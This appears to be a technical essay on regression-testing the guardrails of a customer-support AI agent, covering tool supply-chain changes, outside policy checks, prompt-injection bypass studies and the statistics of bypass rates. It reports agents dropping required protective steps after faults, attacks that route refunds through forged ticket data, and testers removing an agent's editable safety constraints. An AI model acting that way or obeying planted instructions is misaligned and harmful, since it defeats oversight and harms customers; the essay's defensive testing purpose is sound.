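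*The Detour Is the Danger* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents handle faults in tasks that require a protective step first, such as backing up a file before changing it or scanning a document before uploading it. The agents ran on seven models, ranging from GPT-4o mini to DeepSeek V4 Pro, and worked on 12 kinds of task involving files, uploads and database queries. The researchers ran the tasks with no faults, with random faults, and with faults aimed at the protective step. They judged the outcome from the actual files, uploads and queries rather than the agent's claims.

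The agent dropped the protection after the failure in 41 of 249 runs (16.5%) with targeted faults and 9 of 247 (3.6%) with random faults. Part of the difference is because random faults hit the protective step less often. The agent still completed the task in 39 of the 50 runs where it dropped the protection, so a test of whether customers get what they asked for would have passed most of them.

In 84 of the 251 runs without faults (33.5%), the agent acted without the required protection. GPT-4.1 mini never dropped protection after a fault, but it skipped the protection from the outset in 25 of its 36 targeted runs. DeepSeek Flash kept the protection in all 36. The shop therefore has to run the same tickets with its tools working, or it may blame an outage for refunds that the agent would have paid anyway.

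Telling the agent that the protective step had failed did not reliably stop it from continuing without protection. In a further experiment with four models, the agent sometimes received signed evidence of whether the step had worked. In 68 runs, it continued with unprotected operations after the evidence confirmed that the step had failed. DeepSeek V4 Pro dropped protection in 7 of 36 runs when the step could fail once and in 20 of 36 when it could fail three times. Qwen Plus showed no such increase, dropping protection in 13 and 11 runs respectively.

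The researchers then moved the requirement outside the model, into code that checks that the protection is in place just before each sensitive operation. None of the 576 scheduled runs with this check lost protection, while there were 97 losses in the 288 runs without it. The absence of losses is not very surprising, because a check that covers every route to an operation should prevent them all by design, and the researchers tested only the operations they had connected to the check.

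Blocking an action can keep the agent from finishing its task. When the protective step failed, GPT-4o mini finished only 9 of 35 tasks with blocking alone, but 21 of 33 when the system also told it which conditions were missing and how to meet them. The timing of the check also matters. In 112 scripted cases, authorization changed, expired or became unavailable after the agent made its plan. A version that did not check again let every operation through, while one that checked at the moment of action stopped them all.

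To test a release, the shop can cause the tools that a guardrail relies on to fail one at a time and check whether the agent pays refunds without the missing information. An attacker might cause such a failure by overloading a shared service, in which case a wrong refund counts as a bypass rather than an ordinary agent error.

### Pinning, signing and renewed approval

The simplest protection against unexpected updates is version pinning, which means naming an exact release in the configuration so that the agent keeps running it. A shop that had pinned postmark-mcp at 1.0.15 would not have received the harmful line, but one that first installed and pinned the package a few days later would have pinned a release that contained it.

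Pinning a server's version may also fix less than the team thinks. The security company Corelight found that an MCP server in its lab had run with 15 different sets of supporting packages in five weeks, although its configuration named one fixed release. According to Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (2026), the program that launched the server fixed the version of the main package but fetched the supporting packages again whenever it rebuilt the environment. Of the server's 69 packages, 23 changed, including one that handles encryption. Corelight also reviewed 35 servers and found that the recommended installation for 23 of them would pull packages from a public source in a similar way.

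Freezing every package version does keep tools from changing. Corelight installed five servers from a complete list of exact package versions and turned off update checks. Agents started those servers 457 times over the next two weeks, and the installed packages always matched the list. But frozen code misses security fixes. On the day Corelight froze one server, 40 of its packages were already older than the versions the launcher would have fetched. Some flaws may also stay unfixed, because the maintainers do not plan to repair four serious ones in the group of packages that includes the discontinued browser tool. Developers have downloaded the discontinued packages in the study more than 17.3 million times since July 2025. A team that freezes its tools therefore still has to update them and test again after each update.

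Pinning also can't prevent changes to a tool that a supplier hosts, because the organization using the tool controls only the address it calls.

Signed definitions let an agent's application check who wrote a tool's definition and whether anyone has altered it. *ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) proposes that the supplier use a private key to sign each tool's name, description, input and output formats, version number and required permissions. The application checks the signature and compares a hash of the definition, a short fingerprint of its content, with the one it stored when the user last approved the tool. If the definition has changed, the application asks for approval again.

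The signature covers what the supplier declares about the tool, and the code can behave differently. ETDI can include a hash of the tool's interface contract, the formal description of the requests it accepts and the answers it returns. The hash catches changes to the interface, but not new code that keeps the same interface. Bhatt and colleagues give the example of a wallpaper tool whose server starts searching the user's documents under an unchanged version number. If the interface also stays the same, nothing prompts the application to ask for approval again. A dishonest supplier, or someone who steals the supplier's key, can also sign a harmful release with a valid key. The paper presents a design with sample code and doesn't measure how many attacks it stops.

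Renewed approval depends on how carefully people review each request. Shen and colleagues list consent fatigue among their threats, and Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that users must be able to tolerate repeated requests. A tool that gains one small ability at a time could also pass every comparison, because each approval in ETDI's sample code replaces the previous one, and the application compares a new definition only with the latest approved version. The shop could reduce this risk by also showing the reviewer how the definition differs from the one it last tested in full.

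Limiting these reviews to tools that change often would miss some changes, though it would save effort. Over 88.6 days, registry descriptions changed for only 8.6% of 19,099 servers, and the most active 5% accounted for 61% of all changes, according to figures cited in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026). The study that produced these figures, *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026), found that choosing servers by their history of change still left too many outdated descriptions unchecked. It recommends tying each approval to the exact content and periodically checking every server as well.

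Another option is to check what a tool does. *ProbeID* (2026) sends the same test calls to a tool at different times and compares the answers. Across 16 servers, the answers from seven tools drifted over 77 days while every recorded version number stayed the same. Drift doesn't prove tampering, since a tool that reports current conditions should give different answers. In a simulated rug pull, a gate based on these comparisons reduced the share of corrupted calls from 6.3% to 1.7%. But because the method only compares answers, the harmful version of postmark-mcp would probably have passed. It still sent the requested email, and its answer didn't have to mention the copy.

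## When an earlier pass still holds

Before each release, the shop has to decide how many of its bypass tests to run again. The case for running all of them is a short argument:

1. A test result is evidence about the configuration tested.
2. Prompt and tool changes can alter what a guardrail's decision depends on.
3. Reading a change does not reliably show whether it has done so.
4. The team therefore cannot assume that an old result holds for the new configuration.

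The argument for retesting after every change is strong for a rule in the system prompt, because even a small edit can have unexpected effects, as Cartagena and Teixeira found. It is weaker for a check that runs outside the model, because most of the configuration doesn't affect the check's result.

### What an outside check depends on

Correcting a typo in the system prompt creates a new configuration, but that would be an odd reason to discard the test of a database permission. Anyone who relies on a test result assumes that some differences don't matter, and which ones do depends on the guardrail.

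The shop's ownership check, which allows refunds only on a customer's own order, is ordinary code:

decision = f(call, policy, records)

The check's inputs are the call (the tool's name and arguments), the policy (the shop's rule), and the records, which show who placed the order. The system prompt and the model affect only which calls reach the check and are not inputs to it. If the shop edits the prompt and leaves the code, policy and records alone, the same call will get the same decision as before.

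The bypass rate can still change. If q is the share of attack runs in which the model attempts a forbidden call, and r is the share of those attempts that the check lets through, then

bypass rate = q × r

If r is zero for every forbidden call, the bypass rate stays at zero no matter how often the model attempts one. If r is above zero, a prompt edit that raises q also raises the bypass rate. An edit can also change r by leading the model to attempt a different mix of calls.

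In *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026) put the same outside check around two small open-weight models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B. The check limited the agent to the actions its current task needed and stopped confidential data from leaving. The smaller model attempted the attacker's call in 64% of 156 attack runs and the larger one in 84%, but the attacks succeeded in only 1.3% and 7.7%. Dividing successes by attempts gives an r of about 2% for the smaller model and 9% for the larger, so a team that applied the smaller model's rate to the larger one would have underestimated it.

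The list of attacks that the check could not stop did carry over. On both models, every successful attack came from the same task out of 13, in which the agent wrote a false status report with a tool it was allowed to use. The larger model apparently did this in all 12 of its attack runs on that task. A team should therefore keep a list of what got past a check, because it is more likely than the rate to hold for the next version.

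Guardrails that rely on a model were less consistent. A protective prompt barely changed how often the smaller model attempted the attacker's call (from 67% to 65%), but lowered the larger model's rate from 86% to 55%. Spotlighting combined with a detector let 10% of attacks succeed on the smaller model and none on the larger one, where it did better than the outside check. The attacks were fixed, so an adaptive attacker might still succeed against the larger model.

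### Outside checks under attack

An old pass is worth keeping only if the original test was demanding, and most published tests of outside checks use fixed attacks. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, a June 2026 preprint, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack on Progent, an open-source system that compares each tool call with a policy on which tools and arguments the agent may use. The agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B in three AgentDojo environments, and the researchers repeated the whole study three times.

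Across three environments, attacks succeeded in an average of 25.8% of cases with no defense. With Progent, the fixed attack succeeded in 4.2% and the adaptive one in 2.6%. In one environment, no attack succeeded even without the defense. Without that environment, the averages are about 39% with no defense, 6% for the fixed attack against Progent and 4% for the adaptive one.

The adaptive attack made the forbidden action look routine, and this milder wording probably made the agent less likely to carry it out, so the results don't show that Progent resists adaptive attacks better than fixed ones. A language model wrote the policy and could widen it after reading tool results, so a new version of that model would call for a retest. Narisetty and colleagues describe the results as preliminary and not peer reviewed, and their company, LaunchSafe, is building security products on this kind of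 enforcement.

Ma and colleagues tested more defenses, ten in all, with a stronger adaptive attack. Progent, ROPE and DRIFT kept attack success at or below 11% for every type of user request, including the open-ended ones on which filters did badly. DRIFT uses a language model to judge whether an instruction conflicts with the user's task. Adaptive attacks more than doubled the success rate against it, from 2.6% to 6.4% on GPT-4o-mini and from 3.9% to 9.0% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. ROPE and CaMeL, also among the ten, track where data came from. Ma and colleagues consider these two immune to attacks that only change the wording "whenever their policies are correctly specified", but a new tool can easily make those policies incorrect.

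In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) adapted Progent and the central idea of CaMeL to agents whose only tool was a command line. Neither adaptation measurably reduced attack success across five models. With the Progent version, the attack success rate against Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 6.5% to 27.1%. Nguyen and colleagues limit these conclusions to their own adaptations.

Scoring may explain part of the result. The rubric counts a run as compromised if the planted instruction changed what the agent decided to do, so an attempt that the check blocked could still count. The type of tool probably matters too. A policy can tightly restrict a refund tool that takes an order number, but a command line is harder to restrict because it accepts almost anything. If the shop replaced its four tools with a command line, the old results for its outside checks would be of very little use.

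NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* (July 2026) reports a similar pattern from six months of assessments by the company's AI Red Team. Protective prompts and language models acting as judges failed routinely, often because a tester claimed to be an administrator or to be debugging. Agents that ignored unauthorized users were much harder to test. Strict limits on outgoing network connections forced the testers to work through the agent itself, which made their attacks slower and less reliable.

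Even a control that held could leave another route open. When network limits stopped the testers from sending credentials out directly, they could often get the agent to reveal them in the chat. Lists of permitted commands, which also operate outside the model, gave limited protection because ordinary development commands can run whatever code an attacker supplies. NVIDIA gives no success rates and recommends its own sandbox product among others, so its account is better evidence of how controls fail than of how often they do.

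### Ways past an unchanged check

These studies measure how well a check resists attackers but don't compare an agent before and after a release. An unchanged check can protect less of the new version.

An outside check's policy may not cover a new tool. A policy that blocks everything it doesn't list will block the tool until somebody writes a rule for it, while one that lists only forbidden actions will let it through. In a simulation where the model obeyed every attack, Aljumaily and colleagues removed rules at random and scored the worst harm from 0 to 10. The average score was 0.69 with the full policy, 1.62 when each rule had an 80% chance of being kept, and 3.21 when that chance was 60%. The figures depend on the simulated tasks, but they illustrate how a sound outside check can still have gaps in its policy.

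Nobody seems to have measured how often real policies have such gaps. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) finds that the enforcement papers it reviews all assume a correct policy and test only whether the system enforces it. Policy writers may also have reasons to leave the rules loose. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) proposes that each tool's developers write its policy because they know the tool best, but it calls for separate oversight because developers usually prefer the most permissive policy that lets the tool run smoothly.

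An action may also take a path that avoids the check. AI in Testing Daily's *Testing External AI Guardrails End-to-End* (2026) recommends testing whether a background task can call the model directly, bypassing the service that screens its inputs and outputs. NVIDIA guidance notes that an application can inspect a tool call before it runs but cannot monitor any program that the tool then starts. Operating system controls still cover that program.

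Adding a second agent can open another path for planted instructions. CaMeL uses one model to plan actions from the user's request and another, isolated model to read untrusted data. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes a system of several such agents in which an email agent's planning model receives a planted instruction directly. Each agent's design is unchanged, but text that one agent treats as untrusted reaches another as a request.

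Sometimes the ownership check doesn't finish in time. Suppose the shop's application waits two seconds for a result and then issues the refund anyway. A test under light traffic would miss this, but a busy sale or a deliberate flood of requests might expose it. The application should refuse the refund when it gets no result, and testers can confirm that it does by delaying the check on purpose.

A strict policy also makes an agent less useful, which creates pressure to loosen the policy. In Narisetty and colleagues' study, Progent reduced the share of user tasks completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1% and required about 15 times as many model calls per task. In Ma and colleagues' runs without attacks, Progent lowered task completion by at most seven percentage points. One likely reason for the difference is that Narisetty and colleagues used the small Qwen model to write the policies.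 DRIFT caused a larger drop in Ma and colleagues' tests, from 70.2% to 45.6% of tasks completed on Claude Haiku 4.5.

If the shop relaxes a rule after customers complain, the earlier pass no longer applies, because the policy is one of the check's inputs. An over-blocking result can also become outdated even if the policy stays the same. For example, a new prompt that tells the agent to offer partial refunds produces legitimate calls that the unchanged policy may reject. The bypass result would still hold, but the shop would need to test ordinary refunds again.

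### A dependency map for the support agent

A team can't reliably tell from reading a prompt edit how it will affect the model's behavior. It is often easier to tell that an edit cannot affect a particular guardrail at all, and the team can record this in a dependency map.

In the map below, "retest" means the change may alter what the guardrail reads, how it decides, or what happens after it allows an action. "Keep" means the old bypass result is still valid.

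| Change | Prompt rules | Input classifier on tickets | Output classifier on replies | Ownership check on refunds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter system prompt | Retest | Keep | Retest | Keep |
| Edited description of the ticket tool | Retest | Keep | Retest | Keep |
| New model version | Retest | Keep | Retest | Keep |
| New tool that issues store credit | Retest | Keep | Retest | Retest |
| New code for the refund tool, same definition and confirmations | Keep | Keep | Keep | Retest |
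| Wider credential for the refund tool | Keep | Keep | Keep | Retest |
| Shorter time limit for guardrail checks | Retest | Retest | Retest | Retest |

The input classifier checks each ticket before the model receives it, so changing the prompt cannot affect that result, though the new prompt can change the replies that the output classifier checks. Store credit is another way to pay customers, and the ownership check may not be connected to it. The shorter time limit affects even the prompt rules, because tickets that the input classifier used to block may now reach the model unscreened.

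The map marks 15 of the 28 cells "retest", so it would save nearly half the work if the seven changes were released one at a time. When a release combines several changes, the team has to retest every guardrail that is marked "retest" for any of them. Shortening the prompt, adding store credit and widening the refund credential together would leave only the input classifier's earlier result valid. A team that wants to do less testing should therefore release small changes separately.

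Some evidence supports choosing tests based on what changed. *CASPER* (2026) ranks groups of test cases by how likely a change is to make them fail, and reports that this finds regressions effectively on a limited budget. But it leaves changes to tool integrations, which would matter most to the shop, for future work.

The alternative is to rerun everything. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a compact, frozen suite that runs automatically whenever the model, the prompt templates, the retrieval ranking or much of the document collection changes. This avoids judgments about individual guardrails, but it still needs a list of changes that trigger the suite. The framework covers language-model features in general, and its list doesn't mention tools, so a team that copied the list for an agent wouldn't rerun the suite after adding a tool.

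#### A case the map gets wrong

Suppose the agent calls the refund tool with an order number and a customer number, and the ownership check confirms that the order belongs to that customer. The old prompt told the agent to take the customer number from the logged-in account, but an editor cuts that line because the check seems to make it redundant. The agent starts copying the customer number from the ticket instead. Someone who knows another customer's number and order number can now put both in a ticket and get the agent to refund that order. The check approves the refund because the numbers match.

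This edit should be marked "retest" in the map for now, because the prompt determined where one of the ownership check's inputs, the customer number, came from. It is currently marked "keep" because the check doesn't read the prompt itself. That marking will be correct once the application supplies the customer number from the login, so that the model cannot choose it.

Testing the check without the model could have revealed the flaw before the edit. The tester sends the check calls that the agent has never made, including a refund in which the two numbers match but belong to someone other than the logged-in user. Aljumaily and colleagues tested a simple and a more careful version of an argument check this way. Of 33 attack variants that would have caused harm, the simple version allowed 18 and the careful one allowed 6. The two versions performed almost the same with the real models, which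 did not systematically vary their arguments to evade the check. On the smaller model, attacks succeeded in 10% of runs with the simple version and 9% with the careful one. On the larger model, the rates were 21% and 22%.

Direct tests are also easier to repeat than full runs of the agent. *Chronicle* (2026), which proposes replaying recorded runs, notes that rerunning an agent rarely reproduces the same sequence of steps, because the model's output varies and outside data changes. An ownership check should return the same result every time for the same call, policy and records, so the shop can spot-check its "keep" cells with little effort.

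#### Changes that have no row

A map also fails when something changes without anyone recording it. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) describes schema-epoch drift, in which the model writes a tool call based on one release's definition but the application sends it to a different release, for example after a reconnection or a rollback. The call is valid in both releases but can mean something different in each.

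At the shop, this could happen if the payment service changed its order numbers. The model requests a refund for order 10452, and the ownership check correctly confirms that the customer placed it, but the payment service refunds a different order that now has that number in its own system. If the shop rolls back the payment service during an outage, staff may not think of the rollback as a release that needs a test, so the map also needs a row for rollbacks.

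The agent itself may make the unrecorded change. In an article carried by Mondaq in July 2026, the law firm ZwillGen described an assessment of an unnamed consumer assistant. The agent's safety constraints were in ordinary text files that the account it ran under could edit. Starting from the chat window available to any user, the testers gained control of the agent's environment and removed the constraints. The agent was then more willing to help plan attacks.

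The account comes from the firm that sells the testing, and it doesn't identify the product. The August revision, ZwillGen's *When Red-Teaming Agentic AI, the System Can Help Red-Team Itself* (2026), no longer mentions the writable files, but it still says a safety instruction is not an enforceable boundary if the agent can modify it.

An earlier pass for such an agent can stop holding within a single conversation, even if no file in the release records changes. A pass on the ownership check could also stop holding this way if the agent's account could edit the check's policy. NVIDIA recommends that an agent's environment be unable to write or edit its own configuration files. The shop can test this by trying to change each guardrail's code, policy and settings from the agent's account. If any attempt succeeds, the team cannot mark that guardrail "keep" for any change, even one that seems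 unrelated.

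## How many runs it takes to detect a weaker guardrail

For each guardrail marked "retest", the shop has to tell a real change from luck. Suppose 4 of 200 attack tries succeed on version 1 of the agent, and 10 of 200 succeed on version 2. The measured bypass rate has risen from 2% to 5%, but two batches of tries on an unchanged agent could also differ by that much. How many tries the shop needs depends on how small a change it wants to detect and how often it is willing to be wrong.

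### One run per case

A language model usually picks each word partly at random, so the same ticket can lead to a refund on one run and a refusal on the next. Setting the model's temperature, which controls this randomness, to zero doesn't make the results repeatable, because rounding errors in the computation still vary with the hardware and the other requests the server is handling.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much randomness affects the scores of agents that repair software. They ran 12 set-ups ten times each on 500 tasks, for a total of 60,000 runs, and changed nothing between repeats. The gap between a set-up's best and worst score was 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. At temperature zero, one agent solved 19.8% of the tasks in its worst run and 25.2% in its best. Repeats of a task often diverged within the first few percent of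 the text, and these small differences then led to different approaches.

A single run can also exaggerate the effect of one case. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a comparison in which one configuration led another by 0.054 on a single run, and one task contributed an advantage of 0.300. The lead later fell to 0.0035, with a confidence interval that included zero.

Refusals also vary from run to run. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that judging a model by one response per prompt misclassified 7.6% of prompts. It recommends at least three responses per prompt for benchmarks and ten or more for deployment decisions. Even ten is low for rare bypasses. If an attack works on one try in ten, the chance of missing it is 90% with one run, 73% with three, and 35% with ten.

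### What a clean result rules out

Suppose version 2 blocks all of 100 independent tries, meaning that the result of one try has no effect on the others. If the true bypass rate is p, the chance of seeing no bypass in n tries is

(1 − p)ⁿ

A guardrail that fails 3% of the time has a 4.8% chance (0.97^100), or about one in 20, of producing no failures in 100 tries. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the rate at which the chance of such a clean result is exactly 5%. For 100 clean tries, it is 1 − 0.05^(1/100), or 2.95%. Dividing 3 by the number of tries gives nearly the same answer, so it takes about 300 clean tries to bring the bound down to 1% and about 3,000 to reach 0.1%.

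Even a 3% bypass rate is a risk if attackers can keep trying. With 25 independent tries, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.97²⁵, or 53%.

When some tries succeed, the team needs a range of plausible rates. The textbook interval, the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, works badly for rare events, and with no bypasses it shrinks to zero width. Bhardwaj uses the Wilson interval instead, which for an observed rate p̂ in n tries is

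[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 4 bypasses in 200 tries, it runs from 0.8% to 5.0%, and for 10 in 200, from 2.7% to 9.0%. For none in 100, it runs from 0% to 3.7%. The upper end is above 2.95% mainly because a two-sided interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error at each end.

### Repeated tries on unequal cases

The 53% figure assumes that every case has the same bypass rate. A CAISI result tests this assumption. CAISI repeated the attacks in its five injected tasks 25 times each, because a real attacker can often retry easily, and the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%.

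If every attack had succeeded on 57% of independent tries, the chance of 25 failures in a row would have been 0.43²⁵, less than one in a billion, and the average success rate after 25 tries would have been almost 100%. The rates must therefore have differed greatly between tasks. For example, four tasks at 71% and one at zero would average 57% on the first try and 80% after 25. Dependence between tries, such as a provider returning a stored reply, could also have lowered the average after 25 tries, but CAISI's results for each task confirm that attacks succeeded far more often on some tasks than on others.

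The software-repair agents tested by Bjarnason and colleagues show the same pattern. One agent solved 34.4% of tasks on an average try. If every task had been equally hard, it would have solved 88% of them at least once in five tries and 0.5% all five times. It actually solved 52.9% at least once and 15.5% all five times, so it could do some tasks reliably and others almost never.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) explains the limits of the formula. If a request has a fixed 1% chance of succeeding on each independent try, it has a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 tries and a 98% chance in 400. The formula generally gives a wrong answer if the success rate is an average over many requests.

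*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) describes the variation between prompts with a Beta distribution, a family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. The middle row below uses the curve with α = 0.3 and β = 9.7. All three rows have an average rate of 3% per try.

| How the rates are spread | Chance of a success in 25 tries at one case |
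|---|---|
| Every case succeeds on 3% of tries | 53% |
| Rates vary, with just over half the cases below 1% | 32% |
| Three cases in 100 always succeed and the rest never do | 3% |

An attacker who picks a new case at random for each try has a 53% chance of at least one success, however the success rates are spread across cases. Repeating a failed attack is less likely to work than switching to another, because the failure suggests that the case is hard. The shop should therefore record how often each case succeeded, since an overall rate of 3% could come from a few tickets that always work or from a small risk in every ticket.

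### Comparing two versions

A guardrail has regressed if it performs worse in the new configuration than in the old one by more than chance explains. To test for a regression, the team assumes that the bypass rate has not changed and calculates the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. This probability is the p-value. If it is below a level chosen in advance, usually 5%, the difference is statistically significant.

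The shop saw 14 bypasses in 400 tries, 4 with version 1 and 10 with version 2. If the version made no difference, those 14 would be spread at random over the two batches, and version 2 would get ten or more of them 8.6% of the time. A gap that large in either direction would occur 17% of the time. Both probabilities, which come from Fisher's exact test, are above 5%, so the rise from 4 to 10 is not significant at the 5% level.

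The lack of a significant difference doesn't show that the versions are equally safe. An approximate 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of 0.6 percentage points to a rise of 6.6. With 200 tries per version, the shop had only about a one-in-three chance of getting a significant result even if the true rate had risen from 2% to 5%.

The probability of detecting a real change of a given size is called power. The number of tries needed per configuration is approximately

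n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the old and new rates, z₁ is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% level, and z₂ is 0.84 for 80% power. For a rise from 2% to 5%, this gives

n = 7.85 × (0.0196 + 0.0475) / 0.0009 ≈ 590

| Rise in the true bypass rate | Tries needed per configuration |
|---|---|
| 10% to 20% | About 200 |
| 2% to 10% | About 135 |
| 2% to 5% | About 590 |
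| 1% to 2% | About 2,320 |

A stronger guardrail takes more runs to monitor, because a doubling of its bypass rate from 1% to 2% is a change of only one percentage point. For a rise from 2% to 5%, a one-sided test, which looks only for a worse guardrail, lowers the requirement to about 460 runs. It is reasonable if the shop commits to it before seeing the results. Raising the power of a two-sided test to 90% increases the requirement for the same rise to about 785 runs.

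These numbers apply only if the tries are independent. Running 59 cases ten times each also makes 590 tries, but repeating one case provides little information about others. If the rates vary as in the Beta example, the 590 tries are about as informative about that general kind of attack as 325 different cases would be. Repeats are useful for estimating how often a particular attack works, but they can't replace testing different cases.

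### Running the same cases on both versions

The calculations so far treat the two batches as unrelated. If the shop runs the same 200 cases on both versions, it can compare the results case by case. A case with the same outcome on both versions provides no evidence of a change, so McNemar's test uses only the cases that flip. It compares the number that succeed only against version 2 with the number that succeed only against version 1. If the guardrail is unchanged, a flip is equally likely to go either way.

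The totals of 4 and 10 can come from quite different sets of flips.

| Succeeded against both | Only against version 1 | Only against version 2 | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 1.6% |
| 3 | 1 | 7 | 3.5% |
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 5.5% |
| 0 | 4 | 10 | 9.0% |

In the first row, all four old bypasses still work and six new ones appeared. The chance of all six flips going from blocked to bypassed is 0.5⁶, or 1.6%, so the same totals now give a significant result. In the last row, none of the old bypasses recurred, which suggests that the outcomes are mostly luck, and pairing doesn't help.

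Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, use a one-sided version of this test to check whether compressing a model has made it less accurate. They calculate that ignoring the pairing in a typical comparison of this kind overstates the uncertainty by a factor of about 2.2. With roughly 20,000 questions, they could detect a 0.3 percentage point drop in accuracy.

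They also counted how often answers flipped between right and wrong when nothing should have changed. Rerunning the same model with the same command flipped 1.3% of the answers, and using different hardware or serving software flipped up to 2.8%. Accuracy did not drop significantly in any of these cases, because the flips went both ways. A team that treated any single flip as a regression would raise many false alarms.

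Pairing reduces the number of cases needed more when the agent behaves consistently. To detect a rise from 2% to 5%, the team needs about 260 cases instead of about 590 if every old bypass recurs. If each outcome is an independent draw, it still needs about 590. When each case is run several times, the team can compare the share of successful runs. Kübler and colleagues extend their method to these scores with a permutation test, which estimates how often randomly swapping the two versions' results would produce a difference as large as the observed one.

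They recommend removing cases that are unlikely to flip. In a set of 12,032 questions, 5,604 gave the same result in all ten trial runs, and the remaining questions included 86% to 89% of the flips that two compressed models later produced. Removing stable cases could save a security team a lot of money, but it is risky for a bypass suite. Compression adds small errors that mainly affect borderline cases, whereas a new email tool can make an attack succeed that version 1 blocked every time. The shop could use a trimmed suite for small prompt edits and should keep the full one for tool changes.

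### Stopping early and inconclusive results

A team can often use fewer runs by stopping once the answer is clear, but it can't repeat an ordinary significance test after each batch and stop at the first p-value below 0.05. Each extra test adds another chance of a false alarm. A sequential test accounts for the repeated testing with stopping rules set in advance.

Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test keeps a running score that compares how well two possible rates explain the results. Suppose the shop wants to distinguish a bypass rate of 2% from one of 5%, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 20% chance of missing the rise. Each bypass adds ln(0.05/0.02) = 0.916 to the score, and each blocked try subtracts 0.031. The test stops when the score reaches 2.77, which signals a weaker guardrail, or falls to −1.56, which means accepting the 2% rate. By Wald's approximation, the test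 takes about 110 tries on average if the true rate is 2% and 117 if it is 5%, compared with about 190 for a test of fixed size.

If there are no bypasses, the test stops after 51 tries, but the true bypass rate could still be as high as 5.7%. This is consistent with the 20% chance of missing a rise that the shop accepted, but it may be too much risk for a guardrail that protects home addresses. The test also treats the 2% baseline as known. If version 1's rate is an estimate from a few hundred tries, the shop needs a method that accounts for the uncertainty in both versions' rates.

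Sometimes the budget allows too few trials for a clear answer, so Bhardwaj adds "inconclusive" to the usual verdicts of pass and fail. An agent passes if its whole confidence interval is on the safe side of a threshold and fails if the whole interval is on the wrong side. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive. In his example, the agent must succeed at its task at least 85% of the time. An observed success rate of 90% is inconclusive after 50 or 100 trials but passes after 200, when the lower end of the interval is just above 85%.

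If the shop set a 5% limit on bypasses, both of its results would be inconclusive. Version 1's interval reaches 5.03%, even though its observed rate is 2%. Five bypasses in 250 tries, the same rate, would pass because the upper end of the interval would be 4.6%.

### What AgentAssay claims to save

These verdicts are part of AgentAssay, which Bhardwaj published in March 2026. He ran 7,605 trials on five models in e-commerce, customer support and code generation. He tested for general regressions in agents, not for deliberate attacks.

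His case for cheaper testing begins with the claim that detecting a drop of 10 percentage points takes about 100 trials per scenario, with a 5% false-alarm rate and 90% power. This is about right if the old version's success rate is known to be exactly 90%, since the usual one-sided formula then gives 102. But an agent's baseline is usually a measurement too. For a fall from 90% to 80% between two measured versions, his own formula gives

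n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × (0.09 + 0.16) / 0.01 ≈ 215

trials for each version, or 430 in total. The team can reuse stored results for the old version, as Bhardwaj points out, but it needs enough of them, and the provider must not have changed the model in the meantime.

His rule for declaring a regression also makes regressions harder to detect. It requires both a statistically significant result and an observed drop at least as large as the one the test is designed to find. If the true drop is exactly 10 points, the observed drop will be below 10 about half the time, so only about half of such tests will count as failures, not the intended 90%. With 215 trials per version, roughly 40% would be inconclusive and 10% would pass. A team can avoid this by setting the minimum observed drop well below the drop it wants to detect.

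Sequential testing stopped after 22 trials every time instead of 100, a saving of 78%. The number never varied because every agent passed every trial, so these results don't show the savings for an agent that sometimes fails, which could be smaller. In a worked example with a 90% baseline, Bhardwaj expects 52 trials if the agent is unchanged and 34 if its pass rate has dropped to 80%, but his formulas give about 54 in both cases.

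AgentAssay also compares "behavioral fingerprints", which summarize features of an agent's behavior such as its tool use, output length and number of steps. Bhardwaj reports that these had 86% power where pass/fail testing had none. But no agent's pass rate fell in the experiments, so pass/fail testing had no regression to detect. The fingerprints detected other differences in behavior, which might be harmless. Bhardwaj has not yet published tests on agents he deliberately made worse. A security team could treat a changed fingerprint as a reason to run more attacks, but an unchanged one would not show that the guardrail still works, because sending an email to one wrong recipient barely alters the pattern of tool calls.

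The largest claimed saving, 100%, comes from analyzing stored runs instead of making new ones. That can work for checking old records against a new rule, but it cannot show whether a new version has regressed. Bhardwaj himself says that testing for regression requires new runs of that version.

Cost may be less of an obstacle than he suggests. He estimates that 5,000 runs of a complex agent would cost $25,000 to $75,000, at $5 to $15 each, but his own 7,605 trials cost $227, or about three cents each. The shop's comparison of two versions, with 590 tries each, would cost about $35 at three cents a run and $5,900 at $5 a run.

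### False alarms across many categories

An overall bypass rate can hide a serious change in one type of attack, so the shop might test 20 categories separately. If nothing has changed and the tests are independent, each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the chance of at least one false alarm for each release is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

The Holm-Bonferroni correction is a standard remedy, and AgentAssay uses it too. The team sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the first with 5%/20 = 0.25%, the second with 5%/19 = 0.26%, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%, but makes a regression in a single category harder to detect. Finding a rise from 2% to 5% at the 0.25% level takes about 1,110 tries per configuration instead of 590.

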